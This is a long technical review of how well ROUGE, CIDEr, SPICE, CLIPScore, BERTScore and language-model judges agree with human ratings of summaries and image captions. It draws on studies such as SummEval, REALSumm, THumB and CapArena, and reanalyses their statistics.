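Two collections published in 2020 supplied the missing human ratings, but gave very different impressions of ROUGE. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate the summaries that 16 neural systems produced for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The raters could read the article, and scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. To compute the metrics, Fabbri and colleagues used 11 references per article: the original highlights and ten summaries that crowd workers had written for an earlier study by Kryściński and others, who had argued that a single reference leaves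 the summarising task underspecified.

These are some of the system-level correlations (Kendall's tau) with the experts' ratings:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
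| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROUGE was designed to measure content, and the closest quality to that here is relevance. A tau of 0.29 for relevance means that ROUGE-2 and the experts put about 65% of system pairs in the same order, compared with 83% to 89% on the TAC data. ROUGE-L and the experts agree on the order of 54% of pairs for coherence, which is hardly better than chance. CHRF, which counts runs of characters instead of words, did much better on relevance than any version of ROUGE. With only 16 systems, all these figures are imprecise.

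The high correlations with consistency look surprising, since ROUGE never compares the summary with the article. The row for copied passages suggests an explanation. The length of the passages that a summary copies word for word from the article tracked consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2, even though this measure uses no references. A system that copies long passages seldom states anything false, and the copied phrases also tend to match long n-grams in the references. Fabbri and colleagues likewise attribute the correlation to how little most of these systems rephrased. The correlation would probably be weaker for systems that write in their own words.

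Two systems, LEAD-3 and Bottom-Up, show how far ROUGE and the experts could differ. LEAD-3 uses the first three sentences of the article as its summary. Bottom-Up is a neural system that selects content from the article and then writes a summary.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 41.2 | 18.7 | 38.2 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |
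| LEAD-3 | 39.9 | 17.5 | 36.1 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |

Bottom-Up beats LEAD-3 by more than a point on all three versions of ROUGE in the table. New summarisers typically beat the previous best by half a point, and Bottom-Up's lead on ROUGE-1 is more than twice that. But the experts rated LEAD-3 higher on all four qualities, including by 1.4 points out of 5 on coherence.

The human scores in SummEval have weaknesses too. The experts agreed poorly at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (like kappa, this measure corrects for chance). They then reviewed the summaries on which their scores differed widely, with each other's scores visible, and alpha rose to 0.71. Part of that rise may reflect experts moving towards the others' scores. The crowd workers' average scores barely correlated with the experts', so the results for ROUGE might have been very different if the study had relied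 on crowd workers, as many evaluations do.

### REALSumm: workers who counted facts

The other collection, REALSumm, comes from *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). It covers 25 systems, also on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Eleven are extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 are abstractive (they write new ones). The researchers split each reference into about ten short facts, and four crowd workers marked which of these they could infer from each system's summary, rather than rating its quality. After the researchers removed the worker who most often disagreed with the majority on each article, agreement among the remaining workers had an alpha of 0.66.

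One reference in the collection reports Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto and yields 13 facts. A summary by the neural system BART contains seven of them, including the score, the day and Thomas Müller's 27th Champions League goal, so it gets 7/13. It omits that Müller led the celebrations with a megaphone. It gets no credit for saying that the match took place at the Allianz Arena, because the reference does not mention the stadium.

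By this standard, ROUGE-2 had the highest system-level correlation among eight metrics, and its lead was significant both for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together. ROUGE also did best on single summaries. MoverScore and JS-2, which had beaten it on the TAC data, had correlations of only about 0.1 for the extractive systems. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a metric that works on one dataset can fail on another, so researchers have to keep testing metrics on new systems.

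The study also tested Peyrard's concern by keeping only the systems that people rated highest. On the TAC data, ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgements fell as the group got smaller. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation stayed high when the group was all extractive or all abstractive, but in mixed groups every metric lost its correlation with human judgements. Using ROUGE to compare a system that copies text with one that rewrites it therefore requires particular care.

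REALSumm and SummEval used articles from the same corpus and several of the same systems, but their results differ greatly. Differences in how they sampled articles and in what they asked human judges to do help to explain this. REALSumm's judges counted how many of the reference's facts appeared in each summary, so their scores depend on the reference, as ROUGE does. REALSumm also used the recall version of nearly every metric, to fit the human scores. This makes it a favourable test for ROUGE, but also a fair one for anybody who trusts the references and wants to know how much of their content a summary contains. For that purpose, counting shared word pairs was a good substitute for paying people to check facts.

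The SummEval experts could reward any important content in the article, which is closer to what a reader wants but leaves more to personal judgement. *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which introduced the RoSE ratings, warns that people who rate summaries freely may reward features they like in any summary, regardless of the article. Neither protocol is a neutral test of ROUGE, so a reported correlation with human judgement means little unless the reader knows what the raters had to judge.

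### When the references are worse than the summaries

The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are hard to trust. Fabbri and colleagues had experts rate these references, the articles' original highlights, alongside the systems' summaries, without requiring either to match the other. The highlights averaged 3.26 for coherence, 4.47 for consistency, 4.79 for fluency and 3.77 for relevance. LEAD-3, which copies the first three sentences of an article, scored higher on all four. Of the 17 system outputs in the paper's table of human ratings, 14 scored higher than the highlights for consistency and 10 for relevance.

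The highlights began as bullet points on a news website, and the makers of the dataset joined them into a paragraph, which made them less coherent. Some also contain links or teasers for other articles, which the experts treated as invented content. A system that left out this material would lose ROUGE points.

*References Matter* found further evidence of the problem by scoring the highlights, as if a system had written them, against the ten crowd-written references for the same articles. On overlap metrics such as ROUGE, the highlights scored lower than every system's summaries in all cases but one. This could partly reflect a difference in style, since the crowd workers set out to write summaries and the journalists wrote bullet points. Even so, the highlights are a poor standard for judging systems whose output is closer to other people's summaries.

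Adding references helps ROUGE track human judgements. In SummEval, ROUGE's correlation with ratings of individual summaries rose steadily as *References Matter* increased the number of references per article. System-level correlations mostly rose too, but not when ROUGE used only the best-matching reference, particularly for ratings of consistency. Since human references are expensive, other researchers have had language models write extra ones, and report better agreement with human judgements. *References Matter* warns that this could introduce new biases, because model-written summaries of an article vary much less than human ones.

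### Summaries by large language models

Large language models made the conflict between ROUGE and human judgements more obvious. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier models trained on summarisation datasets, although GPT-3's ROUGE scores were much lower. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, cite this as a sign that ROUGE and human preferences had diverged; the best-known study of the question is by Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022). GPT-3 only followed a prompt, whereas the earlier models had learned from the same kind of references that ROUGE uses. They therefore imitated the references' length, wording and choice of content, which raises ROUGE scores even when the references are poor.

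*References Matter* tests whether good references restore the correlation, as they should if bad references were the whole explanation. It uses GUMSum, a collection of 48 texts from 12 genres, each with five summaries that people wrote under detailed guidelines. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated those summaries and the output of four language models from 2024, without knowing which was which. The ROUGE scores below use the best match among the five references.

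| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 44.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 43.5 | 20.0 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | | |

Claude 3.5 had the highest human ratings on three of the four qualities and the lowest ROUGE-2. Llama 3 had the highest ROUGE-2 but the lowest consistency. When the students picked the worst summary of each text, they chose Llama's 20% of the time and Claude's 3%. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 and was the most consistent model, but it had the lowest ratings for coherence and relevance.

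Four models and 48 texts are too few to show that ROUGE ranks language models backwards. The ROUGE-2 scores all lie within 1.3 points of each other, and the average relevance ratings within 0.2. For single summaries, the study found weak or no correlation between ROUGE and the ratings, and extra references did not improve it. The summaries were probably too close in quality for ROUGE to separate, as in the calculation above. The quality of the references can't be the main cause, because they were good. The coherence ratings are also hard to interpret, because coherence is about how sentences fit together and the models had to write only one.

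The paper reports that model-written summaries typically scored higher than human ones, and that a 2024 study by Zhang and others found the same. But in the paper's own results, the average scores for models and people are almost level, and Claude was the only model that scored at least as high as people on every quality. Even so, once a model writes as well as the people who supply the references, the differences between its summaries and the references are as likely to be improvements as mistakes.

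### Rankings that change with the references

When each article has only one reference, ROUGE's ranking of systems changes with the choice of reference, which limits how reliably it can match human judgements. *References Matter* repeatedly ranked 20 systems on the SummEval articles (the original 16 and four language models), drawing the references at random each time. Two rankings by ROUGE-1 had an average tau of 0.51, meaning that they put about a quarter of the system pairs in opposite orders. For each of those pairs, one of the two rankings must be wrong by human judgement unless people see no difference between the systems, so a ranking based on one reference per article gets at least an eighth of all pairs wrong on average.

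| Collection | Texts | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GUMSum | 48 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| DUC 2004 | 489 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The figures are average taus between rankings from different references. On DUC 2004, where summaries could have at most 75 characters, the choice of references made almost no difference to the rankings. The paper suggests that this is because the summaries were short. It would also help that there were ten times as many texts as in GUMSum and that the four models' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 37 to 48, compared with 44 to 47 on GUMSum and 36 to 38 on the SummEval articles. As at TAC, ROUGE's rankings were stable when the systems were far apart and the test set was large.

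The paper recommends avoiding ROUGE when each text has only one reference. A developer with such a dataset can't test whether a ranking changes with the choice of reference, but could do so after writing a second reference for even 50 or 100 of the texts.

### A 2026 test across seven collections

Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 metrics on more than 1,500 human-rated summaries and concluded that ROUGE and BLEU fail systematically on summaries written by language models. Their results for ROUGE-1 vary widely. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the source, and coverage means how much of the important content the summary includes.

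| Source texts | Accuracy (tau) | Coverage (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| News, SummEval | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Scientific papers | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Government reports | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Reddit posts | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| News, one BART system | −0.08 | |
| News, one Bottom-Up system | 0.23 | |
| Patents | 0.80 | 0.74 |

These numbers are weaker evidence about ROUGE than the conclusion suggests. Nguyen and colleagues study only evaluation without references, so they appear to have measured the overlap between the summary and the source document. That rewards copying and is not how summarisation papers use ROUGE. The rows also mix two levels of correlation. Two collections contain only one system each, so their figures must describe single summaries. The figures for SummEval and the patents seem to come from system averages, which usually correlate better with human judgements.

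The rated summaries are also mostly old. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote some of the patent summaries, but all the others come from models trained specifically for summarisation or a similar task. The study therefore provides little evidence about ROUGE on the output of current language models. The GUMSum ratings remain more relevant, although there are few of them.

The patent result is the most favourable to overlap metrics. The researchers had six systems summarise 30 patents and three master's students with technical backgrounds rate the results. They argue that matching words is a sensible test of quality for patents because a synonym can change the legal scope of a claim. The argument is plausible, but the correlations of 0.80 and 0.74 are not statistically significant. One system may also be missing from the calculation, since a tau of exactly 0.80 is possible with five systems but not with six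 unless there are ties.

Three of the systems mostly copied long passages from the patents, which earned them high ROUGE scores but low clarity ratings from the students. Another system, LongT5, turned the patent term "Radio Interface Based Synchronization" (RIBS) into "bribs coordination". ROUGE would count this error as two unmatched words, even though it would make the summary useless to an engineer.

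## How well CIDEr and SPICE track human judgements of captions

CIDEr scores differ most from human judgements on captions that people wrote. In large comparisons from 2015 and 2021, people rated human captions above those of every system, but CIDEr scored several systems higher. SPICE scored human captions above every system in 2015 but not in 2021. On single captions, both metrics agree only moderately with human ratings, and much of that agreement comes from giving low scores to captions that belong to a different picture.

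### Tests before 2015

Early captioning papers mostly used BLEU on single words. *Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description* (Elliott and Keller, 2014) tested this and four other metrics against human ratings of how correctly individual captions described their images. In one collection, Flickr8K, a retrieval system had matched each image with sentences that people had written for the test images, so a caption could describe a different picture. In the other, four versions of a template-filling system had generated the captions. The table gives Spearman's rho.

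| Metric | Flickr8K | Machine-written captions |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.524 | 0.233 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.435 | 0.188 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.429 | 0.177 |
| BLEU, single words | 0.345 | 0.097 |
| TER | −0.279 | −0.044 |

TER counts the edits needed to turn the candidate caption into the reference, so it should correlate negatively with human judgements. Elliott and Keller recommended that researchers stop training captioners on single-word BLEU.

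Every correlation is much weaker on the machine-written captions. Elliott and Keller suggest that this is because the collection was smaller or because machine-written captions are harder to score. The second explanation is more convincing, because 2,040 ratings are enough to measure a correlation to within about 0.05. A retrieved caption can describe a different scene, which makes it easy to score low, while four versions of one system probably made similar mistakes. The machine-written captions also had three references per image instead of five.

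Some metric failures came from wording alone. Experts gave full marks to "A man is attempting a stunt with a bicycle", but METEOR scored it low because it shares no words with the reference, "Bmx biker Jumps off of ramp".

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on PASCAL-50S, a new collection of 1,000 images with 50 human captions each. Crowd workers read one reference caption and two candidates, and chose the candidate more similar to the reference. They never saw the images, as Anderson and colleagues point out. Vedantam and colleagues repeated this with 48 references for each of 4,000 pairs of candidates. CIDEr and METEOR agreed with the workers' choices more often than BLEU and ROUGE did.

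This test suited CIDEr very well because CIDEr is meant to measure how close a caption comes to what most people write, and the workers judged exactly that. The result is weaker evidence that CIDEr gives higher scores to captions that describe the image better.

### The 2015 COCO challenge

The organisers of the 2015 COCO captioning challenge collected 255,000 human judgements of 15 systems, a set of human captions and a random entry. Crowd workers answered five questions about captions for 1,000 images, with three workers per question. For example, they judged whether a caption was at least as good as a human one and rated its correctness and level of detail from 1 to 5.

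People preferred the human captions to every system's. CIDEr ranked the human captions seventh and METEOR ranked them fourth. SPICE was the only metric that ranked them first, and the only one with the same top five systems as people.

Anderson and colleagues correlated each metric with the workers' answers across the 15 systems and the human captions. These are some of their values of Pearson's r:

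| Metric | At least as good as human | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 tended to be lower for entries with more detailed captions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that only SPICE rewards detail. The evidence is weak, because a correlation of 0.46 across 16 entries has a p-value of 0.07.

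### How much depends on the human captions

SPICE's correlation of 0.88 comes from only 16 data points, one of which is an outlier. The human captions scored 0.074 on SPICE, while the 15 systems scored between 0.046 and 0.064. In machine translation, outliers like this made a useless metric seem to correlate well with human judgements.

SPICE would still have a high correlation without the human captions. The paper gives the SPICE score of every entry, which is enough to work out a lower limit:

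1. The squared deviations of the 16 SPICE scores from their mean add up to 680, in units of 0.001 squared. Without the human captions, the sum is 407.
2. With r = 0.88, a straight line fitted to the human judgements leaves 1 − 0.88² = 22.6% of the 680 unexplained, or about 153.
3. Removing a point and refitting the line can't increase the unexplained amount.
4. For the 15 systems alone, the line therefore leaves at most 153 of 407 unexplained, or 38%. The correlation is at least √0.62 = 0.79.

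CIDEr's 0.43 probably depends much more on the human captions. People rated those captions well above the systems' captions, but CIDEr scored them in the middle, which lowers the correlation no matter how well CIDEr ranks the systems. So the gap between 0.88 and 0.43 probably exaggerates SPICE's advantage for a developer who only wants to compare systems with one another.

### A much smaller lead on single captions

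Anderson and colleagues also tested the metrics on single captions, where SPICE was barely ahead of CIDEr. The table gives Kendall's tau. Composite is a collection of about 12,000 human ratings of captions written by people or generated by two systems.

| Collection | SPICE | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
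| Composite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | |

Two metrics can perform almost equally on single captions but very differently on whole systems, because averaging over 1,000 images leaves mainly the errors that always favour the same entry. CIDEr rewards typical wording, so an entry that consistently uses less typical wording than another loses points on image after image. The human captions in the COCO challenge may have lost points this way.

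The two tests also used different kinds of captions and numbers of references. Machines wrote most of the COCO captions, and each image had 40 references, while people wrote all the Flickr8K captions, with five references per image. SPICE strongly favours detail when there are 40 references, which may have helped it rank the human captions first. A researcher with five references per image therefore can't expect a correlation of 0.88.

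### Did SPICE win by tying?

PASCAL-50S includes 1,000 pairs in which machines wrote both captions. Anderson and colleagues considered these the most important pairs, because the main purpose of a metric is to identify the better system. SPICE was the most accurate metric on them in 2016. When Berger and colleagues repeated the test for their 2025 survey, also with five references, SPICE came last:

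| Metric | Accuracy in 2016 | Accuracy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| CIDEr | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| METEOR | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| SPICE | 68.2% | 49.5% |

SPICE's accuracy dropped by 18.7 points, while the other metrics changed by at most 1.5 points. The random choice of references can't explain this drop, since SPICE's accuracy varied by less than a point between draws.

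Tied scores are the likely cause. The 2016 paper counted a metric as correct if it scored the caption that people preferred at least as high as the other one. Berger and colleagues describe accuracy as scoring the preferred caption higher, which suggests that they counted ties as misses. SPICE produces many ties because it counts small numbers of tuples. For example, two poor captions with no matching tuples both score zero. SPICE's accuracy fell by only about two points on pairs that included at least one human caption. This fits the explanation, because human captions more often have some matching tuples.

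If the treatment of ties is the only difference, SPICE ordered 49.5% of the machine pairs correctly, tied on 18.7% and got 31.8% wrong. Counting each tie as half correct, the average result of guessing, gives an accuracy of 59%, about the same as BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L and clearly below CIDEr and METEOR. Berger and colleagues don't report the number of ties, so this is an inference. Still, SPICE's first place in 2016 shouldn't count as evidence that it is better at comparing two machine captions.

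### THumB: better systems, and people still ahead

By 2021, captioning systems scored far above people on automatic metrics, and human captions ranked 250th on the COCO leaderboard. Kasai and colleagues tested whether the systems' captions were actually better with THumB, a set of ratings for 500 COCO images, each with one human caption and captions from four systems. They rated each caption's precision and recall from 1 to 5, averaged the two, and subtracted points for problems such as bad grammar.

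The researchers rated the captions themselves, without knowing who or what had written each one. One person scored the captions, and another checked and corrected the scores. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, but the second rater could see the first one's scores, so these figures are weak evidence of how closely independent raters would agree.

| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Overall | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIPScore |
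|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 23.7 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 26.4 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 25.6 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 24.3 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 21.0 | 0.746 |

The human captions scored highest on both precision and recall, but their lead over VinVL-large was greater on recall (0.38 points) than on precision (0.28). Machine captions were usually correct but left out important parts of the picture. One photograph showed a burst hydrant whose spray made a rainbow. The machine caption "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street" got 5 for precision but 3 for recall, because it left out the rainbow, and its CIDEr score was 205. The human caption mentioned the rainbow and got 5 for both, but its CIDEr score was only 121. Another machine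 caption had "spewing" instead of "spraying", and its CIDEr score was 139, 66 points lower than the first.

CIDEr and SPICE both ranked the four systems in the same order as people did, and misplaced only the human captions. Across the four systems, Pearson's r with the overall human score is 1.00 for CIDEr and 0.99 for SPICE. Adding the human captions lowers r to 0.02 for CIDEr and 0.46 for SPICE. Four systems are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that a single entry can determine whether CIDEr appears to track human judgements.

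SPICE ranked the human captions first in 2015, but here it ranked them fourth of five. The systems had improved by 2021, and each caption had four references instead of 40, so detail probably added less to its SPICE score. These data don't show how much each change contributed to the lower rank. Either way, the 2015 result doesn't justify using SPICE to decide whether a system captions images as well as people do.

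Kasai and colleagues also criticise how SPICE treats a misidentified object. If a caption calls an otter a dog, the wrong object lowers precision and the missing otter lowers recall. Any details attached to the dog also fail to match. A caption that leaves out the otter loses only recall, so it can score higher. THumB avoids this by deducting the mistake from precision and then scoring recall as if the caption had said "otter".

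CLIPScore, which uses a neural network to compare the caption with the image, correlated better with the THumB ratings of single captions than metrics that use only text. Kasai and colleagues attribute this to its greater sensitivity to recall. CLIPScore rated the human captions highest, but only 0.007 above VinVL-large, a much smaller lead than they had in the human ratings.

### The 2025 survey's tests

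Berger and colleagues tested the five most popular metrics and a range of newer ones on single captions from Flickr8K, Composite, THumB, Polaris and Reformulations. Polaris has 131,020 ratings of captions from ten models. Reformulations contains machine captions whose errors people have corrected, and a metric should score the corrected version higher than the original.

In the table, the Reformulations column gives accuracy, the THumB column gives Pearson correlation (r), and the other columns give Kendall correlation (tau). Polos is a metric trained on human ratings. EnsembEval is the survey's own weighted combination of nine metrics.

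| Metric | Flickr8K, experts | Flickr8K, crowd | Composite | THumB | Polaris | Reformulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 0.462 | 49.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.323 | 0.199 | 0.325 | 0.187 | 0.462 | 53.1% |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.223 | 0.390 | 0.185 | 0.512 | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.375 | 0.224 | 0.521 | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.244 | 0.404 | 0.210 | 0.509 | 67.6% |
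| These five combined | 0.437 | 0.233 | 0.385 | 0.231 | 0.523 | 66.0% |
| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.344 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.515 | 80.8% |
| Polos | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.580 | 0.434 | 0.578 | 73.0% |
| EnsembEval | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.617 | 0.466 | 0.588 | 81.4% |

CIDEr and SPICE track the five sets of ratings nearly equally well, and neither is consistently ahead. On the corrected captions, however, SPICE is right about two thirds of the time, while CIDEr does little better than chance. A correction to an object or attribute might change only a word or two, and therefore few of the n-grams that CIDEr compares, whereas SPICE compares objects and attributes directly. A developer who wants to catch factual errors in captions therefore has some reason to prefer SPICE to CIDEr, though CLIPScore did much better than both.

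Reporting all five popular metrics adds little information. A weighted combination of them, which also includes versions of BLEU with shorter n-grams, beats the best single metric on only two of the six tests (THumB and Polaris), by less than 0.01 each time. This suggests that the metrics make many of the same mistakes. Improvements on all five are much weaker evidence than improvements on five independent tests would be.

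According to the survey, the five metrics correlate less well with human ratings than all the others it examined. This is true on four of the five sets of ratings, but on Polaris, CIDEr's correlation (0.521) is slightly higher than CLIPScore's (0.515).

Berger and colleagues examined captions where the combined score was closer to the human rating than single metrics were. Many of these captions mentioned something that the references left out. One correctly mentioned a blanket that was in none of the references. Polos, which uses references, scored it low, a metric that uses only the image scored it high, and the human rating was in between. CIDEr and SPICE can't score such a detail as correct either, because they don't use the image.

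### Rejecting bad captions and ranking good ones

A metric's correlation with human judgements over all captions in a collection reflects both how well it tells the worst captions from the rest and how well it ranks the rest. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that tau-c is exactly the sum of a term for each ability.

Suppose a collection has n rated captions, of which n_L have the lowest possible score and n_A have a higher one. Kendall's tau compares every pair of captions:

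- If both captions have the lowest score, people rated them equal, so the pair adds nothing.
- If one has the lowest score and the other a higher one, the pair tests detection. There are n_L × n_A such pairs. The share that the metric orders correctly, with its ties counted as half, is known as the AUC (area under the curve). Correct minus incorrect pairs therefore come to n_L × n_A × (2 × AUC − 1).
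- If both are above the lowest score, the pair tests ranking. Correct minus incorrect pairs among these captions determine their own correlation, tau_A.

Adding up the pairs and dividing by the denominator of tau-c gives:

tau = w_det × (2 × AUC − 1) + w_rank × tau_A

w_det = 2m / (m − 1) × n_L × n_A / n²

w_rank = m × (m_A − 1) / ((m − 1) × m_A) × n_A² / n²

Here m is the number of different human scores in the collection, and m_A is the number above the lowest. The weights depend only on the human ratings, so they are the same for every metric.

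In the Polaris test set, 23.7% of the ratings are the lowest of five possible scores. The detection weight is 2.5 × 0.237 × 0.763 = 0.45, and the ranking weight is 0.9375 × 0.763² = 0.55. The best metric in Zhang and colleagues' ranking was a model judge with an AUC of 0.967 and a tau_A of 0.335. Detection contributes 0.45 × 0.934 = 0.42 to its tau, and ranking contributes 0.55 × 0.335 = 0.18. About 70% of its total tau of 0.605 comes from detection.

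| Collection | Ratings with the lowest score | w_det | w_rank | Best metric's tau | Share from detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 28% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.663 | 61% |
| Polaris | 24% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 70% |
| Flickr8K, experts | 58% | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.599 | 86% |
| Flickr8K, crowd | 88% | | | 0.404 | 97% |

(The crowd ratings use tau-b, for which there are no fixed weights.)

On the experts' ratings of Flickr8K, a perfect ranking of the acceptable captions would add only 0.16 to tau. At least 0.29 of SPICE's 0.45 and 0.28 of CIDEr's 0.44 must therefore come from detecting captions of the wrong picture. Flickr8K was the main test of caption metrics for years, but it mostly measured this ability. Captioning systems now rarely produce such captions, so Flickr8K results are weak evidence of whether a metric can tell which of two systems is better.

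Detection is also easy in the newer collections. In Polaris, about two thirds of the image–caption pairs have only one rating, nearly always the lowest. Zhang and colleagues separated these pairs from the others with an AUC of 0.98 by comparing the meaning of each caption with that of its closest reference, without using the image.

Separating the two terms can change which metric scores higher. On Polaris and two related collections, CLIPScore has a higher tau than BLEU-1 over all captions but a lower one among those above the lowest score. For example, with the Polaris weights, a metric with an AUC of 0.96 and a tau_A of 0.18 would have a total tau of 0.51, while one with an AUC of 0.85 and a tau_A of 0.24 would have a total of only 0.45, despite ranking acceptable captions better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BLEU-1 can use the references to detect small differences in content and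 wording, while CLIPScore was designed to tell matching captions from mismatched ones. Adding references to CLIPScore removes most or all of BLEU-1's advantage among captions above the lowest score.

On Composite, however, CIDEr and SPICE were worse at ranking acceptable captions than every metric that used the image. Their tau_A was 0.31 and 0.32 respectively, while the metrics that used the image scored between 0.43 and 0.53. CIDEr and SPICE were also worse at detection. Combining the tau_A figures with the survey's correlations gives an AUC of about 0.72 for CIDEr and 0.75 for SPICE, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for the metrics that used the image.

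A developer usually wants to know which of two captions for the same image people would prefer. Zhang and colleagues tested how well metrics predict this on 539 pairs from Polaris, counting a tie as half correct. SPICE matched human preferences on 62% of the pairs, ROUGE-L on 64% and the best model judge on 73%. With so few pairs, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Even large collections can contain little evidence on this question, because most of their comparisons are between captions of different images.

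Some of the learned metrics in these comparisons were also trained on captions from the test sets, which can inflate their scores. CIDEr and SPICE don't have this problem because neither is trained on human ratings.

### Long captions

Most of the captions in these collections are a single short sentence, but current vision-language models often write a paragraph. CIDEr-D is practically useless for comparing such a paragraph with ordinary COCO references because it penalizes differences in length. A 40-word description compared with a 10-word reference keeps about 0.0004% of its similarity, so it scores almost zero whether it is excellent or false.

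Longer references don't solve the problem. A 225-word description is only 10% shorter than a 250-word reference, but CIDEr-D's length penalty cuts its similarity to 0.02% of the unpenalized value. For texts this long, CIDEr-D mainly measures whether the description and reference have almost the same number of words.

SPICE has no length penalty, but true details that the references omit still lower a caption's precision. If the references contain 30 tuples, a short caption with six tuples, all of which match, has an F1 of 2 × 6 / (6 + 30) = 0.33. A long description with 60 tuples, all of them true but only 15 of which match, has the same F1, 2 × 15 / (60 + 30) = 0.33, although it covers two and a half times as many of the reference tuples.

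*CapArena* (2025) tested metrics on detailed captions with more than 6,000 human comparisons between pairs of captions. People judged the captions of the best models, such as GPT-4o, to be as good as human ones or better, while most open models were behind. In the 2015 and 2021 results, human captions were still clearly ahead. A metric that rewards similarity to a human caption is harder to justify when a model can write a better one.

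Some of the older metrics, especially METEOR, agreed reasonably well with people on single pairs in *CapArena*. But they consistently favoured some models over others, which made their model rankings unreliable. Models used as judges did well on both single pairs and rankings. In 2016, SPICE had shown the opposite pattern to the older metrics in *CapArena*, with moderate agreement on single captions and a high correlation for whole systems. Since agreement on single captions doesn't guarantee agreement on rankings, or the reverse, a developer who wants to rank captioning models needs evidence that the metric ranks models correctly, preferably on captions as long as those the models write.

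## Learned metrics and language models as judges

Researchers have tried to overcome the weaknesses of ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE by using neural networks. Some of these networks compare numerical representations of texts and images, and others learn to predict human ratings. The newest are general-purpose language models prompted to rate a text. Most of these networks match human judgements of single captions better than the older metrics do, but published results can exaggerate their advantage.

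### BERTScore: matching words by meaning

A language model such as BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) by an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses this similarity to give partial credit for words that ROUGE counts as mismatches.

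BERTScore pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token, and averages the similarities to get recall. It does the same in the other direction for precision. For a reference with tokens x₁ to xₘ and a candidate with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

recall = 1/m × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = 1/n × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The final score is usually their harmonic mean. Users can also give rare tokens more weight, as CIDEr does.

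The BERTScore paper compares two sentences with the reference "people like foreign cars". ROUGE-1 gives "people like visiting places abroad" an F-score of 0.44 and the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", only 0.25. If the paraphrase's four words have similarities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.96 to their counterparts, its BERTScore is the average, 0.89. The other sentence should score lower because it has no good match for "cars".

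Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range, so the software can rescale them using the average score b of random sentence pairs: (score − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but readers need to know whether a paper used it and which language model produced the embeddings.

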